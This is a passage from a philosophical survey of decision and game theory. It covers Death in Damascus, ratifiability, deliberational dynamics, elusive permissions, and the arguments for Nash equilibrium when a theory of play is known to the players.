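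She values each city at 4.5, which is odd because she is certain to die tomorrow. The figure comes from asking how she would fare in each city while holding fixed her uncertainty about where Death already is. Evidential theory avoids this oddity by evaluating each choice on the supposition that she makes it. If she stays, she dies in Damascus, which is worth 0. If she goes, she dies in Aleppo after paying for the journey, which is worth −1. So she should stay, and learning that she will stay makes no difference, because the calculation already supposed it. For the same reason, evidential theory passes the stability test in every problem.

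This has a drawback, which Schwarz illustrates with two boxes in *Back to ratificationism?*. If the predictor foresaw that the decider would open the black box, she put two dollars in it and a million in the white one. If she foresaw that the decider would open the white box, she put one dollar in it and a thousand in the black one. An evidential decider opens the black box to get two dollars instead of one. As the decider reaches for it, she knows that the white box holds a million and that her choice cannot affect the contents. The woman who stays in Damascus likewise knows that she would live if she went to Aleppo.

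### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential theory, came to doubt its advice in Newcomb's problem. A decider may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he foresaw that she would take it alone, and nothing if he foresaw her taking both. Evidential theory favours taking only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there. Causal theory favours taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

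Jeffrey's proposal in 1983 was to choose only ratifiable options, those that have the highest expected utility on the supposition that the decider has settled on them. He left the definition informal. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes it exact. Write U(b | a) for the causal expected utility that option b has on the supposition that the decider takes option a. Then

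a is ratifiable if and only if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every option b.

If she takes only the opaque box, it holds the million, and taking both would bring $1,001,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If she takes both, the opaque box is empty, and taking it alone would bring nothing instead of $1,000, so taking both is ratifiable. Jeffrey's test therefore gives the same answer as causal decision theory. In Damascus, U(go | stay) is 9 and U(stay | stay) is only 0, while U(stay | go) is 10 and U(go | go) is −1, so neither option is ratifiable.

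Stability amounts to ratifiability if a sound option is one that maximises causal expected utility. Nash equilibrium is the counterpart for games.

Skyrms also proves that a decider who can predict how she will respond to new information can be certain, before she receives it, that she will choose a ratifiable option. The information may come only from thinking further. Suppose she knows that she will then choose an option with the highest expected utility, and knows which option she would choose after each thing she might learn, even where there is a tie. To learn that she will choose option a is then to learn only that she will learn one of the things that would lead her to choose a. Given each of those things, a does at least as well as its rivals. It therefore also does at least as well as them on the supposition that she chooses it, which makes it ratifiable.

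Since nothing in Damascus is ratifiable, no decider there can have all of this self-knowledge. If she doesn't know how she would break a tie, she can still know that she will maximise expected utility, but only if p is exactly 0.55 and nothing she learns will shift it. At any other credence she may maximise expected utility, but she can't know that she will. Premise 1 of the argument for stability is therefore a strong assumption. A causal decider in Damascus cannot settle on a city and know that her choice is rational, so either the problem has no solution or the premise is false.

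In other problems several options are ratifiable. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives an example in which the predictor, Demon, is a rational player who wants only to guess correctly how a fair coin landed. Only the decider sees the coin. She announces Up or Down, and Demon, who has already predicted her plan, then makes his guess. The payoffs make Up plainly better for her after heads, and everybody knows this. After tails, Up gives her 40 if he guesses heads and 28 if he guesses tails, while Down gives her 0 if he guesses heads and 44 if he guesses tails.

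If Demon also predicted Up after tails, her announcement gives him no useful information and he guesses at random. Up is then worth (40 + 28)/2 = 34 and Down is worth (0 + 44)/2 = 22. If he predicted Down after tails, he treats Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, so Up is worth 40 and Down is worth 44. Each option is therefore best for her, supposing she takes it.

Weatherson finds four views among causal theorists about such problems. Some compare 34 with 44 and choose Down. Others compare the totals, 34 + 40 = 74 and 22 + 44 = 66, and choose Up. A third group permits either choice, and James Joyce's answer depends on what the decider expected to do when she began deliberating. Weatherson uses Demon's knowledge of how the decider chooses, since Demon could not interpret her announcement without it, but he never states in the paper that a solution must be knowable.

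### Deliberation and indecision

Skyrms treats deliberation as a process in which the decider keeps revising her credences about what she will do. If staying currently looks better, she becomes a little more confident that she will stay. This changes her credence about where Death is, so she recalculates and revises again. One version of the rule applies to whichever option looks better than her current average:

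new credence = (k × old credence + gain) / (k + gain)

The gain is the option's expected utility minus the average of all the options' expected utilities, weighted by her credence that she will take each one. The number k measures her caution. Suppose k is 10 and her credence p that she will stay starts at 0.5. Staying then has an expected utility of 5 and going has 4, so the average is 4.5 and the gain from staying is 0.5. Her credence that she will stay rises to (5 + 0.5)/10.5, or about 0.524, then to about 0.535, and keeps approaching 0.55. If she started above 0.55, going would look better and her credence that she will stay would fall. At 0.55 neither option offers a gain, and the process stops.

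Schwarz argues that indecision is the right attitude here, since deciding on either option would give the decider reason to choose the other. But he asks why finding that staying looks better should make her slightly more confident that she will stay. Huttegger suggests in answer that if she expects to choose as her decision theory recommends, learning what it currently favours is evidence about what she will do.

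When there are several equilibria, the process may also lead the decider to a worse one. Skyrms describes a friendly demon who predicts which of two boxes she will take and has put a prize in that box, worth 1 if it is the first and 2 if it is the second. Both choices are ratifiable. But if she starts out 90 per cent confident that she will take the first box, she values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. She therefore becomes still more confident that she will take the first box, and ends up with 1 when the other equilibrium would have given her 2.

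The process also doesn't settle where the woman in Damascus should go. She ends with a credence of 0.55 that she will stay, but tomorrow she must be in one city or the other.

### Leaving it to chance

Game theorists handle this kind of difficulty with mixed strategies, and Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, applies the same remedy to a single decider. He adds lotteries over the original options and assumes that Death can foresee which lottery she chooses but not its outcome. Suppose she picks a city by tossing a fair coin. If Death is in Damascus, she gets 0 or 9 with equal chance, and if he is in Aleppo, she gets 10 or −1. Her expected payoff is 4.5 either way. Any other lottery makes her more likely to go to one of the cities, and if Death waits there, her expected payoff is below 4.5.

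The coin is ratifiable if her credence that Death is in Damascus, supposing she tosses it, is 0.55. Every lottery is then worth 4.5, so none is better than the coin. She can know both that tossing it is sound and that she will toss it. Her choice remains sound even after she sees the coin send her to Aleppo, because the result is no evidence about where Death is.

All this depends on what Death can foresee. Skyrms points out that a demon might predict the lottery's outcome, and that the drawbacks of randomising might outweigh its benefits. If Death foresees the result of the coin toss, the decider dies either way and the toss is worth −0.5, the average of 0 and −1.

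Schwarz raises the same difficulty for indecision in *Decision problems without equilibria*. If Death can foresee how the decider's indecision will end, remaining undecided means certain death, while each city on its own seems to offer a fair chance of survival. So indecision is unstable too. In one of his variants, Death is always right about people who remain undecided but right only 60 per cent of the time about people who make a straight decision. Choosing a city outright therefore gives her a 40 per cent chance of living, while hesitating gives her none. It seems obvious that she should just pick a city, though neither choice is ratifiable.

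A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that a theory that treats indecision as both an option and the end point of deliberation will require and forbid the same thing. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but he thinks it can still be the solution to a decision problem. In his view, any account that allows this must count the penalties of indecision.

### When nothing is ratifiable

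Harper calls problems without a ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and accepts that causal theory makes no recommendation in them. But Schwarz thinks decision theory should work as an instruction for building an ideal agent and should cover as many situations as possible. When no option is ratifiable, he isn't sure whether every option is forbidden, the theory gives no verdict, it is indeterminate what the agent may do, or a backup rule takes over.

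The knowability requirement is compatible with the first two proposals, since it does not imply that every problem has a solution. But they preserve stability by leaving the woman in Damascus without a solution, even though she still has to choose.

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, supplies a backup rule and draws a stronger conclusion, that a rational choice need not be ratifiable. The usual objection to staying is that going is better, supposing she stays. But staying is better supposing she goes, so the objection leads her back to staying, and Weirich gives it no weight. He says that one option opposes another if it is better supposing the decider takes the other, and no chain of such comparisons, each step at least as good as the last, leads back to the other. The decider discards every opposed option, then takes the remaining option with the highest expected utility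 on the supposition that she takes it. In Damascus, neither option is opposed, and staying is worth 0 while going is worth −1, so she should stay. Weirich proves that every problem with finitely many options has at least one unopposed option, so his rule always gives an answer in such problems.

This answer passes the stability test in its original wording. She can know that staying is sound by Weirich's rule, and it remains sound when she knows that she will stay, because the rule evaluates each option on the supposition that she takes it. Weirich rejects premise 3, that an option is unsound whenever it does worse than another on all her evidence. His rule therefore separates stability from ratifiability, but it does so by recommending a choice that she knows is worse for her than the alternative.

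A harder question for ratifiability is whether a ratifiable option, where there is one, always beats the others. Skyrms devised a problem with three shells, and Spencer gives it these payoffs:

| | Predictor foresaw A | Foresaw B | Foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Take C | 0 | 10 | 9 |

Only A is ratifiable. But it is hard to believe that the decider should give up 9 or 10 for 5 unless she is already confident that she will take A. Harper answers that she can toss a coin between B and C. The toss yields an average of 9.5 whichever of the two the predictor foresaw, and it is ratifiable as long as the predictor expects a mixture of B and C.

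Schwarz blocks this escape with a case in which a god, Dionysos, also foresees how indecision ends. A man can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If Dionysos foresaw either of the first two, he is waiting there with a mildly unpleasant orgy, worth −1. If he foresaw Homs, he is about to release a gas that will kill everyone in Aleppo and Damascus, so being in either city is worth −25. The man will be tortured if he goes to Homs, which is worth −20 if Dionysos foresaw it and −10 otherwise. Homs is the only ratifiable choice, because a man who is sure he is going there is also sure that the other cities are about to be gassed. Most people would prefer the orgy, and Weirich's rule lets him choose either Aleppo or Damascus. Schwarz is undecided, but notes that someone could defend going to Homs much as causal theorists defend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, by saying that it is no use wishing the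 god had expected a less rational visitor.

### Predicting one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that a person cannot predict her own choice while she is deliberating, even by giving each option a probability. Wolfgang Spohn likewise argues against Jeffrey's practice of assigning probabilities to acts. If they are right, the woman in Damascus has no credence p, and Skyrms's process cannot begin.

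Krister Bykvist gives a reason for a related view, which Spencer quotes and answers in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*. Bykvist's reason is that deliberating about an act has no point for someone who believes that she will do it, because she has nothing left to settle, or for someone who believes that she won't, because she no longer treats it as a serious possibility. This is persuasive for outright belief, but it does not extend to a credence of 0.55, which leaves the matter unsettled.

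Levi's stronger claim has an awkward consequence when the predictor is perfect. The woman's credence that Death is in Damascus must then equal her credence that she will stay there. If she can't have a credence about whether she will stay, she can't have one about where Death is, which she needs to calculate causal expected utility. A follower of Levi would have to say that merely deliberating prevents a person from having any opinion about where someone else already is.

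The decider can test whether staying is ratifiable without predicting her own choice. She only has to judge where Death would be on the supposition that she stays. Weirich says he does not assume that the decider knows what he will choose, or even that he will choose rationally. He assumes only that the decision, once made, leaves the decider certain of the payoff. Premise 1 can be weakened in the same way, to say that the decider learns what she will do only in deciding to do it. Levi's claim is then no objection to stability, though it is still an objection to Skyrms's account of how she reaches it.

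Spencer adds that deliberation can serve its purpose without self-prediction. That purpose is to avoid impermissible options, and a decider can rule out every option that would be impermissible if she chose it, even if she has no idea yet which of the remaining options she will choose.

### Options that are permissible until chosen

An option is elusively permissible, in Spencer's phrase, if the decider may take it when she is going to take something else but would be wrong to take it if she did. On causal theory, both cities fit this description when the woman is certain what she will do. If she is going to Aleppo, she may stay in Damascus, and if she stays, she ought to have gone. Spencer argues that no option can be like this:

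1. If a fact makes an option permissible, the fact would still have held if the person had chosen that option.
2. If a fact makes an option permissible, the option is permissible whenever the fact holds.
3. If an option were elusively permissible, some fact would make it so.
4. So the option would still have been permissible if she had chosen it, and its permissibility is not elusive after all.

Premise 2 follows from a common view about explanation, that whatever makes something so guarantees it. For premise 3, Spencer says that an elusive permission depends on what the person chooses, and that nothing could explain this dependence if the permission were a brute fact. The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Spencer defends it by saying that permissions are meant to be used, and nobody could use one that lapsed when used. He also appeals to a case about belief. A man's record may make it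 likely that he would be a good politician, while his believing so would be strong evidence that he wouldn't. The man does not seem entitled to believe it, however likely it is at present.

A convinced causal theorist can still reject premise 1. On her view, staying is permissible partly because the woman is confident that she will go, and the woman would unsurprisingly lack this confidence if she had decided to stay. The theorist will find the politician case persuasive only if she thinks that permissible choices resemble permissible beliefs.

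Spencer objects to only some permissions that depend on which option is chosen. Suppose someone who moves to a city will come to prefer it to a town, while someone who moves to the town will like both equally. Moving to the town may then be permissible only for someone who actually moves there. Anyone who moves to the town is therefore permitted to do so.

In the 2019 paper, Spencer ties the point more directly to knowledge. On his view, the fact that an option maximises some quantity can be a person's reason for choosing it only if she is in a position to know that fact and would still be in that position on the supposition that she chooses the option. This condition is close to accessibility and stability combined. He then proposes that a decider should maximise the best quantity that can guide her in this way, which is causal expected utility in most problems and something closer to evidential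 expected utility in problems like Death in Damascus.

In Spencer's example, an envelope holds $40 and two boxes hold $100 between them. If a reliable predictor foresaw that the decider would take one of the boxes, he put all the money in the other, and if he foresaw that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The expected utilities of the boxes always add up to 100, so at least one box is worth 50 or more and causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. The envelope is not ratifiable either, since someone who takes it thinks that each box holds $50. Yet someone who takes a box can expect to find it empty, and Spencer thinks that the decider must take the envelope. The proposal gives the intuitive answer here, but it depends on the assumption that a sound option must be able to guide the decider, which Srinivasan and Hughes deny.

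Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, discuss an ethical case without a predictor, in which someone has only two options. AWFUL creates a person with a miserable life, and GODAWFUL creates a different person with an even worse one. According to moral actualism, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good for actual people as that of any alternative. If she chooses AWFUL, the only actual person affected would have been better off under GODAWFUL, by never existing. So AWFUL is wrong and GODAWFUL was permissible. If she chooses GODAWFUL, the verdicts reverse. She knows beforehand that whatever she does will be wrong and that the permissible option is the one she won't take.

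Almost everyone thinks that AWFUL is permissible and GODAWFUL is not, whichever she chooses. The case therefore supports Spencer against theories that generate elusive permissions, but it also shows that ruling out such permissions doesn't settle what she should do. Spencer's own view, stable actualism, permits only options that are best for actual people and would still be best if chosen, provided that such options exist. Neither option here qualifies. One way of completing the view makes both options wrong. On another, she should minimise regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best alternative for the people who would exist if she chose it. If the two lives are worth −10 and −100, and never existing counts as 0, the regrets are 10 and 100, so she should choose AWFUL.

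Minimising regret, like similar tests, can rule out an option by comparison with an alternative that it also rules out. Campbell and Kaczmarek describe Wilma, who can remain childless, have a miserable child, or undergo a burdensome cure and have a happy one. On their figures, remaining childless carries a regret of 2, because having the miserable child would be better for Wilma. Having the miserable child carries a regret of 1, and the cure carries none. The theory therefore requires her to have the happy child, despite the considerable burden on her, only because she could also have wrongly had the miserable one.

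### When knowing the answer changes the answer

In the cases so far, the trouble has come from the decider's knowledge of what she will do, or simply from what she does. In this invented case, it could come directly from her knowing the answer. She may open one of two boxes. Box B holds 10. Box A holds 100 unless she knows beforehand that A holds more than B, in which case A holds 0.

Suppose she knows that A holds more. Then A holds 0 and B holds more, so what she knows is false, which is impossible. So she does not know that A holds more, which means that A holds 100 and is the better box, though she cannot know this beforehand.

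If she reasons well, there is a worse problem. Let M be the claim that A holds more:

1. M is true if and only if she does not know M, by the rule for filling the boxes.
2. If she knows M, then M is true.
3. So she does not know M, and M is true.
4. But if she knows 1 and 2, she can deduce M from them, and so she knows M.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. The Knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960, arises in much the same way from sentences about whether anyone knows them, such as "Nobody knows that this sentence is true". Löb's theorem deals with a related situation, with proof in place of knowledge.

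Unlike a sentence that refers to itself, the boxes need somebody to fill them according to what the decider knows. So one response is to deny that anyone could do this for a decider who knows the rule and draws every consequence of it. Another uses Roy Sorensen's notion of a blindspot, a claim that could be true but that a particular person could not know. "It is raining and Ann does not know it" is a blindspot for Ann, though Bob can know it. Similarly, M is a blindspot for the decider, but a bystander who sees that she has not worked it out can know it. If she follows the deduction herself, either she no longer knows that the rule holds or her deduction does not give her knowledge.

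If the solution is whichever option will turn out best, then the solution is to open A, and the case is a counterexample to accessibility. Jackson's doctor case was already a counterexample, but the doctor could have learned from a laboratory test which drug was the cure. This decider can't learn beforehand that A holds more, because learning it would make it false.

Expected utility theory can handle the case as it stands. Let q be her credence that A holds 100. Opening A then has an expected value of 100q, which is more than 10 whenever q is above 0.1. If her credence is 0.9, the expected value is 90. She can therefore know that opening A is sound without knowing that it holds more.

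A small change to the case creates a problem for expected utility too. Suppose A holds 100 unless the decider knows that opening A has the higher expected utility, in which case it holds 0. If r is her credence that she knows this, A is worth 100(1 − r) to her, so opening A has the higher expected utility as long as r is below 0.9. A decider who is unsure what she knows can have an r of 0.5. A is then worth 50 to her, and she can know that opening it has the higher expected utility, but if she does know this, the box is empty. Williamson's models include people like her, who know something even though it is far from certain on their evidence that they know it.

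The result is different for a decider who always knows what she knows and what she doesn't, as the logic S5 requires. If she knew that opening A was sound, r would be 1, A would be worth nothing and opening it would not be sound. So she doesn't know it, and she knows that she doesn't, which makes r equal to 0 and A worth 100. Opening A is then sound by the standard of expected utility, but she cannot know that it is. If she could also deduce everything that follows from what she knows, she would know it, and the contradiction would return. The ideal reasoners of game theory have both abilities, so they could never face this problem while knowing its rules.

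## Why a theory for games should survive being known by the players

In the last example, somebody filled the boxes according to what the decider knew. In a game, nobody has to set this up, because the other players can respond to the right answer themselves. If Bob knows what a theory recommends to Ann, he can prepare for it, and following the recommendation may then be a mistake. Publicity, the third reading of the requirement, excludes theories that fail in this way.

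John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern relied on this idea in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme 2002) describes their method as indirect. They assumed that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists and worked out what it could recommend to players who know it.

In matching pennies, this settles a good deal. Ann wins 1 from Bob if their coins match, and he wins 1 from her if they differ. Any theory that recommends one side of the coin to each of them gives somebody a reason to disobey:

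| Ann is to show | Bob is to show | Who gains by disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Bob |
| Heads | Tails | Ann |
| Tails | Heads | Ann |
| Tails | Tails | Bob |

Suppose instead that the theory prescribes that Ann show heads with probability p. Bob knows p but not which side she will show. She averages 2p − 1 if he shows heads and 1 − 2p if he shows tails, and he will choose whichever is worse for her. At p = 0.7 he shows tails and she averages −0.4. The only value of p at which he can't exploit his knowledge of the theory is 0.5, where she averages 0. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so a theory that both of them know must prescribe that each show heads with probability 0.5.

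Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has a strategy that guarantees her the highest average payoff she can secure whatever her opponent does. The indirect argument leads to these strategies. John Nash extended the argument to games in which the players' interests are not directly opposed.

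### Nash's version

In his 1950 Princeton dissertation, Nash argued that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce and use it, and that knowing what to expect of the others should not lead any player to depart from it. The players therefore have to know the full structure of the game, and Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation" of equilibrium. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), he never published the argument elsewhere.

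The part of the argument that concerns publicity has three premises:

1. The theory recommends exactly one strategy to each player.
2. Each player knows the theory and expects the others to follow it.
3. Each player maximises her expected utility given that expectation.
4. So if the theory is sound, the strategies it recommends form a Nash equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that the recommended strategies are not an equilibrium. Then some player, say Ann, has another strategy that would do better against what the theory recommends to everyone else. By premise 2 she expects the others to do as the theory recommends, and by premise 3 she therefore does something else herself. The theory has recommended a strategy to her that a rational player who knew the theory would not choose, so it is not sound. In symbols, a sound theory has to satisfy

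Uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy t open to i,

where sᵢ is the strategy recommended to player i, s₋ᵢ is the list of strategies recommended to the others, and Uᵢ is player i's expected utility. The condition resembles ratifiability, but what the player takes as given here is the other players' choices.

A theory that survives being known can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Streb (2015), in *Nash's interpretations of equilibrium*, discusses a problem that the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot posed in 1838. Two people each own a mineral spring and decide separately how much water to sell. Suppose that production is free and the price is 8 minus the total quantity. If each sells 2, the price is 4 and each earns 8, the most they can earn if they sell equal amounts. But an owner who expects the other to sell 2 does better to sell 3,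 since the price is then 3 and she earns 9. A theory that recommends 2 to each therefore fails once they know it. If each sells 8/3, each earns only about 7.1, but neither can do better by changing alone. Cournot saw that the owners could keep to the more profitable quantities only under an enforced formal agreement.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz objected to Cournot in 1945 that a player can't tell what is rational until she knows what the others will do, and she can't know this if they are trying to be rational too. An owner who expects the other to sell 2 will sell 3. If the other foresees this, he will sell 2.5, and if she foresees that, she will sell 2.75. At each step, an owner relies on a guess about the other that the next step overturns. The indirect argument avoids this regress by starting with a complete recommendation and checking whether the players would keep to it. Streb thinks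 that Nash solved Hurwicz's problem, since players who know the game can work out the equilibrium and play it immediately. But each has a reason to play it only if she expects the other to play it too, which premise 2 assumes.

### How the players come to know the theory

One way to support premise 2 is to imagine a game theory book that every player has read and trusts, and that every player knows the others have read and trust. If the book's advice is not an equilibrium, at least one player who expects the others to follow it has a reason not to follow it herself. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa made much the same point in their 1957 textbook, but they declined to adopt equilibrium as a general standard for how to play because many games have several equilibria.

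Another version replaces the book with an agreement. The players talk beforehand and agree on a strategy for each of them, but nobody can enforce the agreement. It is self-enforcing if no player gains by breaking it while the others keep it, which is again the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that even an equilibrium may not be self-enforcing. Suppose that, in the story of the two hunters, hares are now worth 1.5 to a hunter who has them to herself, but still 1 to each if both go after them. As before, a shared deer is worth 2 to each and hunting the deer alone is worth 0. Both hunting the deer is still an equilibrium. But each hunter now wants the other to hunt the deer whatever she plans to do herself, since this raises her own result from 0 to 2 if she hunts the deer and from 1 to 1.5 if she hunts hares. She would therefore promise to hunt the deer even if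 she intended to break the promise. The other hunter learns nothing from her promise, so he has as much reason to doubt her as he did before they spoke.

In Michael Bacharach's version of the argument, which Sugden sets out, the players learn the solution by reasoning alone. Suppose it can be proved that Ann must choose a particular strategy, using only the description of the game and the players' common knowledge that they are all rational. Bob has the same premises and can follow the same proof, so he knows what Ann will choose. If there is also a proof of what Bob must choose, Ann knows his choice too. Since both are rational, each then chooses a best reply to the other's strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. The argument relies on what Bacharach calls "transparency of reason", the principle that whatever one player can establish by reasoning, the others know that she has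 established. Artemov proves a similar result for definitive solutions.

Transparency lets Bob predict Ann's choice only if her reasons determine it. If she regards heads and tails as equally good and picks one on a whim, Bob cannot deduce which she will pick. The argument therefore needs a strong form of premise 1, which says that exactly one strategy is rational for each player.

### A theory that allows several strategies

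Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently rejected this premise in 1984. They held that common knowledge of rationality rules out some strategies but often leaves a player with several, and that her choice among them depends on her credences about what the other players will do. The remaining strategies are called rationalizable.

A theory that allows several strategies can also survive being known. Van Damme's test is that every strategy the theory allows must be a best reply to some belief that gives zero probability to the strategies it excludes for the other players. In matching pennies, where Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ, a theory that lets each player show either side passes. Ann can reasonably show heads if she thinks Bob will show heads. He can reasonably do that if he thinks she will show tails, which she can reasonably do if she thinks he will show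 tails, and so on. So publicity leads to Nash equilibrium only if the theory also recommends a single strategy to each player.

Defenders of premise 1 can reply that a theory that allows everything does not help Ann choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wrote in 1988 that the basic task of game theory is to identify the strategies rational players will follow, and they constructed a procedure for selecting one equilibrium in each game. But a player's need for definite advice is not evidence that reason can supply it. Sugden compares the premise that every game has a unique solution to the assumption in ordinary decision theory that a rational person can always rank her options.

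Publicity cannot select one equilibrium in the original story of the two hunters, since both equilibria survive being known. A book that tells each hunter to play her part in whichever equilibrium she likes may leave one of them waiting for the deer while the other catches hares. Nash suggested that players might have informal reasons to single out one equilibrium, and Thomas Schelling later argued that people often coordinate on whichever one stands out to them. Premise 1 can then be true, but only because of a convention or a shared sense of what stands out, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

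### Opponents who don't know the theory

Actual opponents may never have heard of the theory, in which case premise 2 is false. In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) trace this worry to a 1956 article by Daniel Ellsberg about a "reluctant duelist". If Ann thinks that Bob will show heads 60 per cent of the time, she expects to average 0.2 by always showing heads, but only 0 by tossing a coin, as the theory recommends.

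The coin is at least safe, since it averages 0 whatever Bob does. But this argument from caution doesn't depend on whether the players know the theory, and it can lead to a different recommendation from the argument that does, as a variant of matching pennies shows. The first number in each cell is Ann's utility and the second is Bob's.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann shows heads | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
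| Ann shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, Ann shows heads half the time and Bob shows heads a third of the time, which gives Ann an average payoff of 2/3. But if Bob always shows tails and Ann keeps to her equilibrium strategy, she averages only 1/2. If she showed heads a third of the time instead, she would average 2/3 whatever he did.

A theory known to both players could not recommend this cautious strategy to Ann. If Bob knew that Ann would show heads a third of the time, he would always show heads, and Ann could then get 2 by always showing heads herself. Such a theory has to recommend the half-and-half mixture to her, although the cautious strategy guarantees her the same average whatever Bob does. Hurwicz complained in 1953 that playing an equilibrium strategy could be unwise because it may bring considerable losses if the other player does something else. So even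 when a game has only one equilibrium, it isn't obvious that a player should play her part in it or expect the payoff it would give her.

### Why toss the coin?

A further difficulty is that, even if both players have read the book, tossing a coin is never Ann's only rational choice, whatever she believes about Bob. The expected utility of a mixed strategy is an average of the expected utilities of the strategies it mixes, so it can't be higher than all of them. If Ann thinks Bob is equally likely to show either side, then heads, tails and tossing a coin are all worth 0 to her. If she thinks he is even slightly more likely to show heads, she should show heads.

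Sugden points out that this undermines the argument from transparency. If the half-and-half mixture were the only rational strategy for both players, Ann would expect Bob to show each side equally often. Every strategy would then be equally good for her, so the mixture would not be the only rational one. Matching pennies therefore has no unique solution in the strong sense, and the advice to toss a coin survives being known only in the weaker sense that nobody gains by ignoring it.

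Ann might say that she tosses the coin to keep Bob from working out what she will do. This is a good reason if she would otherwise choose by reasoning that he can reproduce. But if he has read that she will toss a coin, he will think both sides equally likely whether or not she tosses it. His uncertainty protects her, so a whim that he cannot predict would serve just as well.

Harsanyi's answer was that the payoffs in the table are never quite the true ones. Suppose each player gets a tiny extra benefit or cost from showing heads, which varies from one occasion to the next and which only that player knows. If it is a benefit half the time, Ann can show heads when it is a benefit and tails otherwise. She then has a definite reason for each choice, but her choices look like coin tosses to Bob. Harsanyi remarks in the seminar recorded by Kuhn and colleagues that almost all equilibria can be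 understood in this way. Sugden replies that this avoids the difficulty only by denying that anyone could face exactly the payoffs in the table. If the matching pennies table is accurate, Ann still has no reason to mix.

In 1987 Aumann proposed a different reading, on which the probability of one half is Bob's credence that Ann will show heads. Ann can just choose a side, and the equilibrium is between the players' beliefs. To show that rational players will have such beliefs, Aumann assumes that people who have had exactly the same information must assign the same probabilities. Sugden finds it astonishing that Ann and Bob are supposed to deduce, without any psychological evidence, how likely she is to have an impulse to show heads. This would follow if each body of information supported only one set of credences. Nobody has shown that it does, and Sugden thinks assuming so takes as much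 faith as assuming that every game has a unique solution.

Nash's dissertation contains a second account of equilibrium, the mass-action interpretation, in which players don't need to flip a coin or know the theory. He imagined large populations playing the game repeatedly against randomly drawn opponents and learning from experience which strategies work best. If the share of people using each strategy settles down and everyone uses only strategies that do best, those shares form an equilibrium. For example, half the people in Ann's position might always show heads and the other half always tails. This interpretation can explain why an equilibrium appears among people who know very little about the game, but someone who will play only once can't use it to decide what to do.

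### Whether such a theory exists

The indirect argument shows that if a theory recommends one strategy to each player and is sound even when everyone knows it, then it recommends equilibria. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are included. A theorist therefore always has a candidate to recommend in such games, unlike the causal decider in Damascus, who had none when she had no lottery to choose. But Nash's theorem doesn't show that any equilibrium is what the players rationally ought to choose. Someone who thinks that reason allows several strategies in matching pennies can accept both results.

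Risse (2000), in *What Is Rational About Nash Equilibria?*, examines six arguments for advising people to play equilibrium strategies in games played only once. They are von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument and the arguments from self-enforcing agreements, transparency, the absence of probabilities for what opponents will do, regret, and correlated equilibrium, a generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on related signals. Risse concludes that each argument either fails entirely or has a very limited scope, and that Nash equilibrium is of no use as rational advice in such games.

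The problem with mixed strategies supports this verdict on transparency, because the argument needs exactly one rational strategy for each player and matching pennies doesn't provide one. The argument from agreements is of some use, since it explains why players who can't enforce a bargain shouldn't bother making one that somebody would gain by breaking. The conditional itself still holds. Anyone who writes a book of advice for all players and recommends one strategy to each has to recommend an equilibrium, whether or not a particular reader would be wise to follow it.

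### Knowing what the other player believes

Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published a version of the argument in 1995 that concerns the players' conjectures, their credences about what the others will do, and doesn't mention a theory. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) summarises the result for two players. If each knows the other's conjecture and that the other is rational, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The players also have to know each other's payoffs. Common knowledge is unnecessary when there are only two players.

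To prove this, suppose Ann gives positive probability to Bob's showing heads. She knows that he is rational and knows his payoffs and his conjecture about her, so heads must be a best choice for him given that conjecture. The same holds for everything else she thinks he might do, and for everything he thinks she might do. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium requires.

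In matching pennies, Ann wants the coins to match and Bob wants them to differ. Suppose Ann's credence that Bob will show heads is 0.6. Bob knows this and knows that she is rational, so he is certain that she will show heads. Ann knows that he is certain of this and that he is rational, so she should be certain that he will show tails, which contradicts her credence of 0.6. The contradiction disappears only when each player's credence that the other will show heads is 0.5.

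The theorem does not predict what the players will do. Ann and Bob can satisfy all of its conditions and both show heads. It also requires them to know a great deal about each other's minds, and Brandl and Brandt say that its assumptions go far beyond the players' rationality. An authoritative book would explain how Ann knows Bob's conjecture, but that explanation reintroduces premise 2. With three or more players, two of them may also disagree about a third, and then no single mixed strategy represents what the others expect of that player.

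A theory can require less than knowledge of the other player's conjecture. Each player might instead assume that the other is rational and has correct beliefs, which is closer to knowing only that the other is rational. This mutual assumption holds in every two-person zero-sum game, but not in general when there are more players.

Brandl and Brandt do without mutual knowledge of rationality altogether. They consider rules that pick out a set of plausible actions for each player, both in a given game and in every smaller game that results from removing some of the actions. They impose two conditions:

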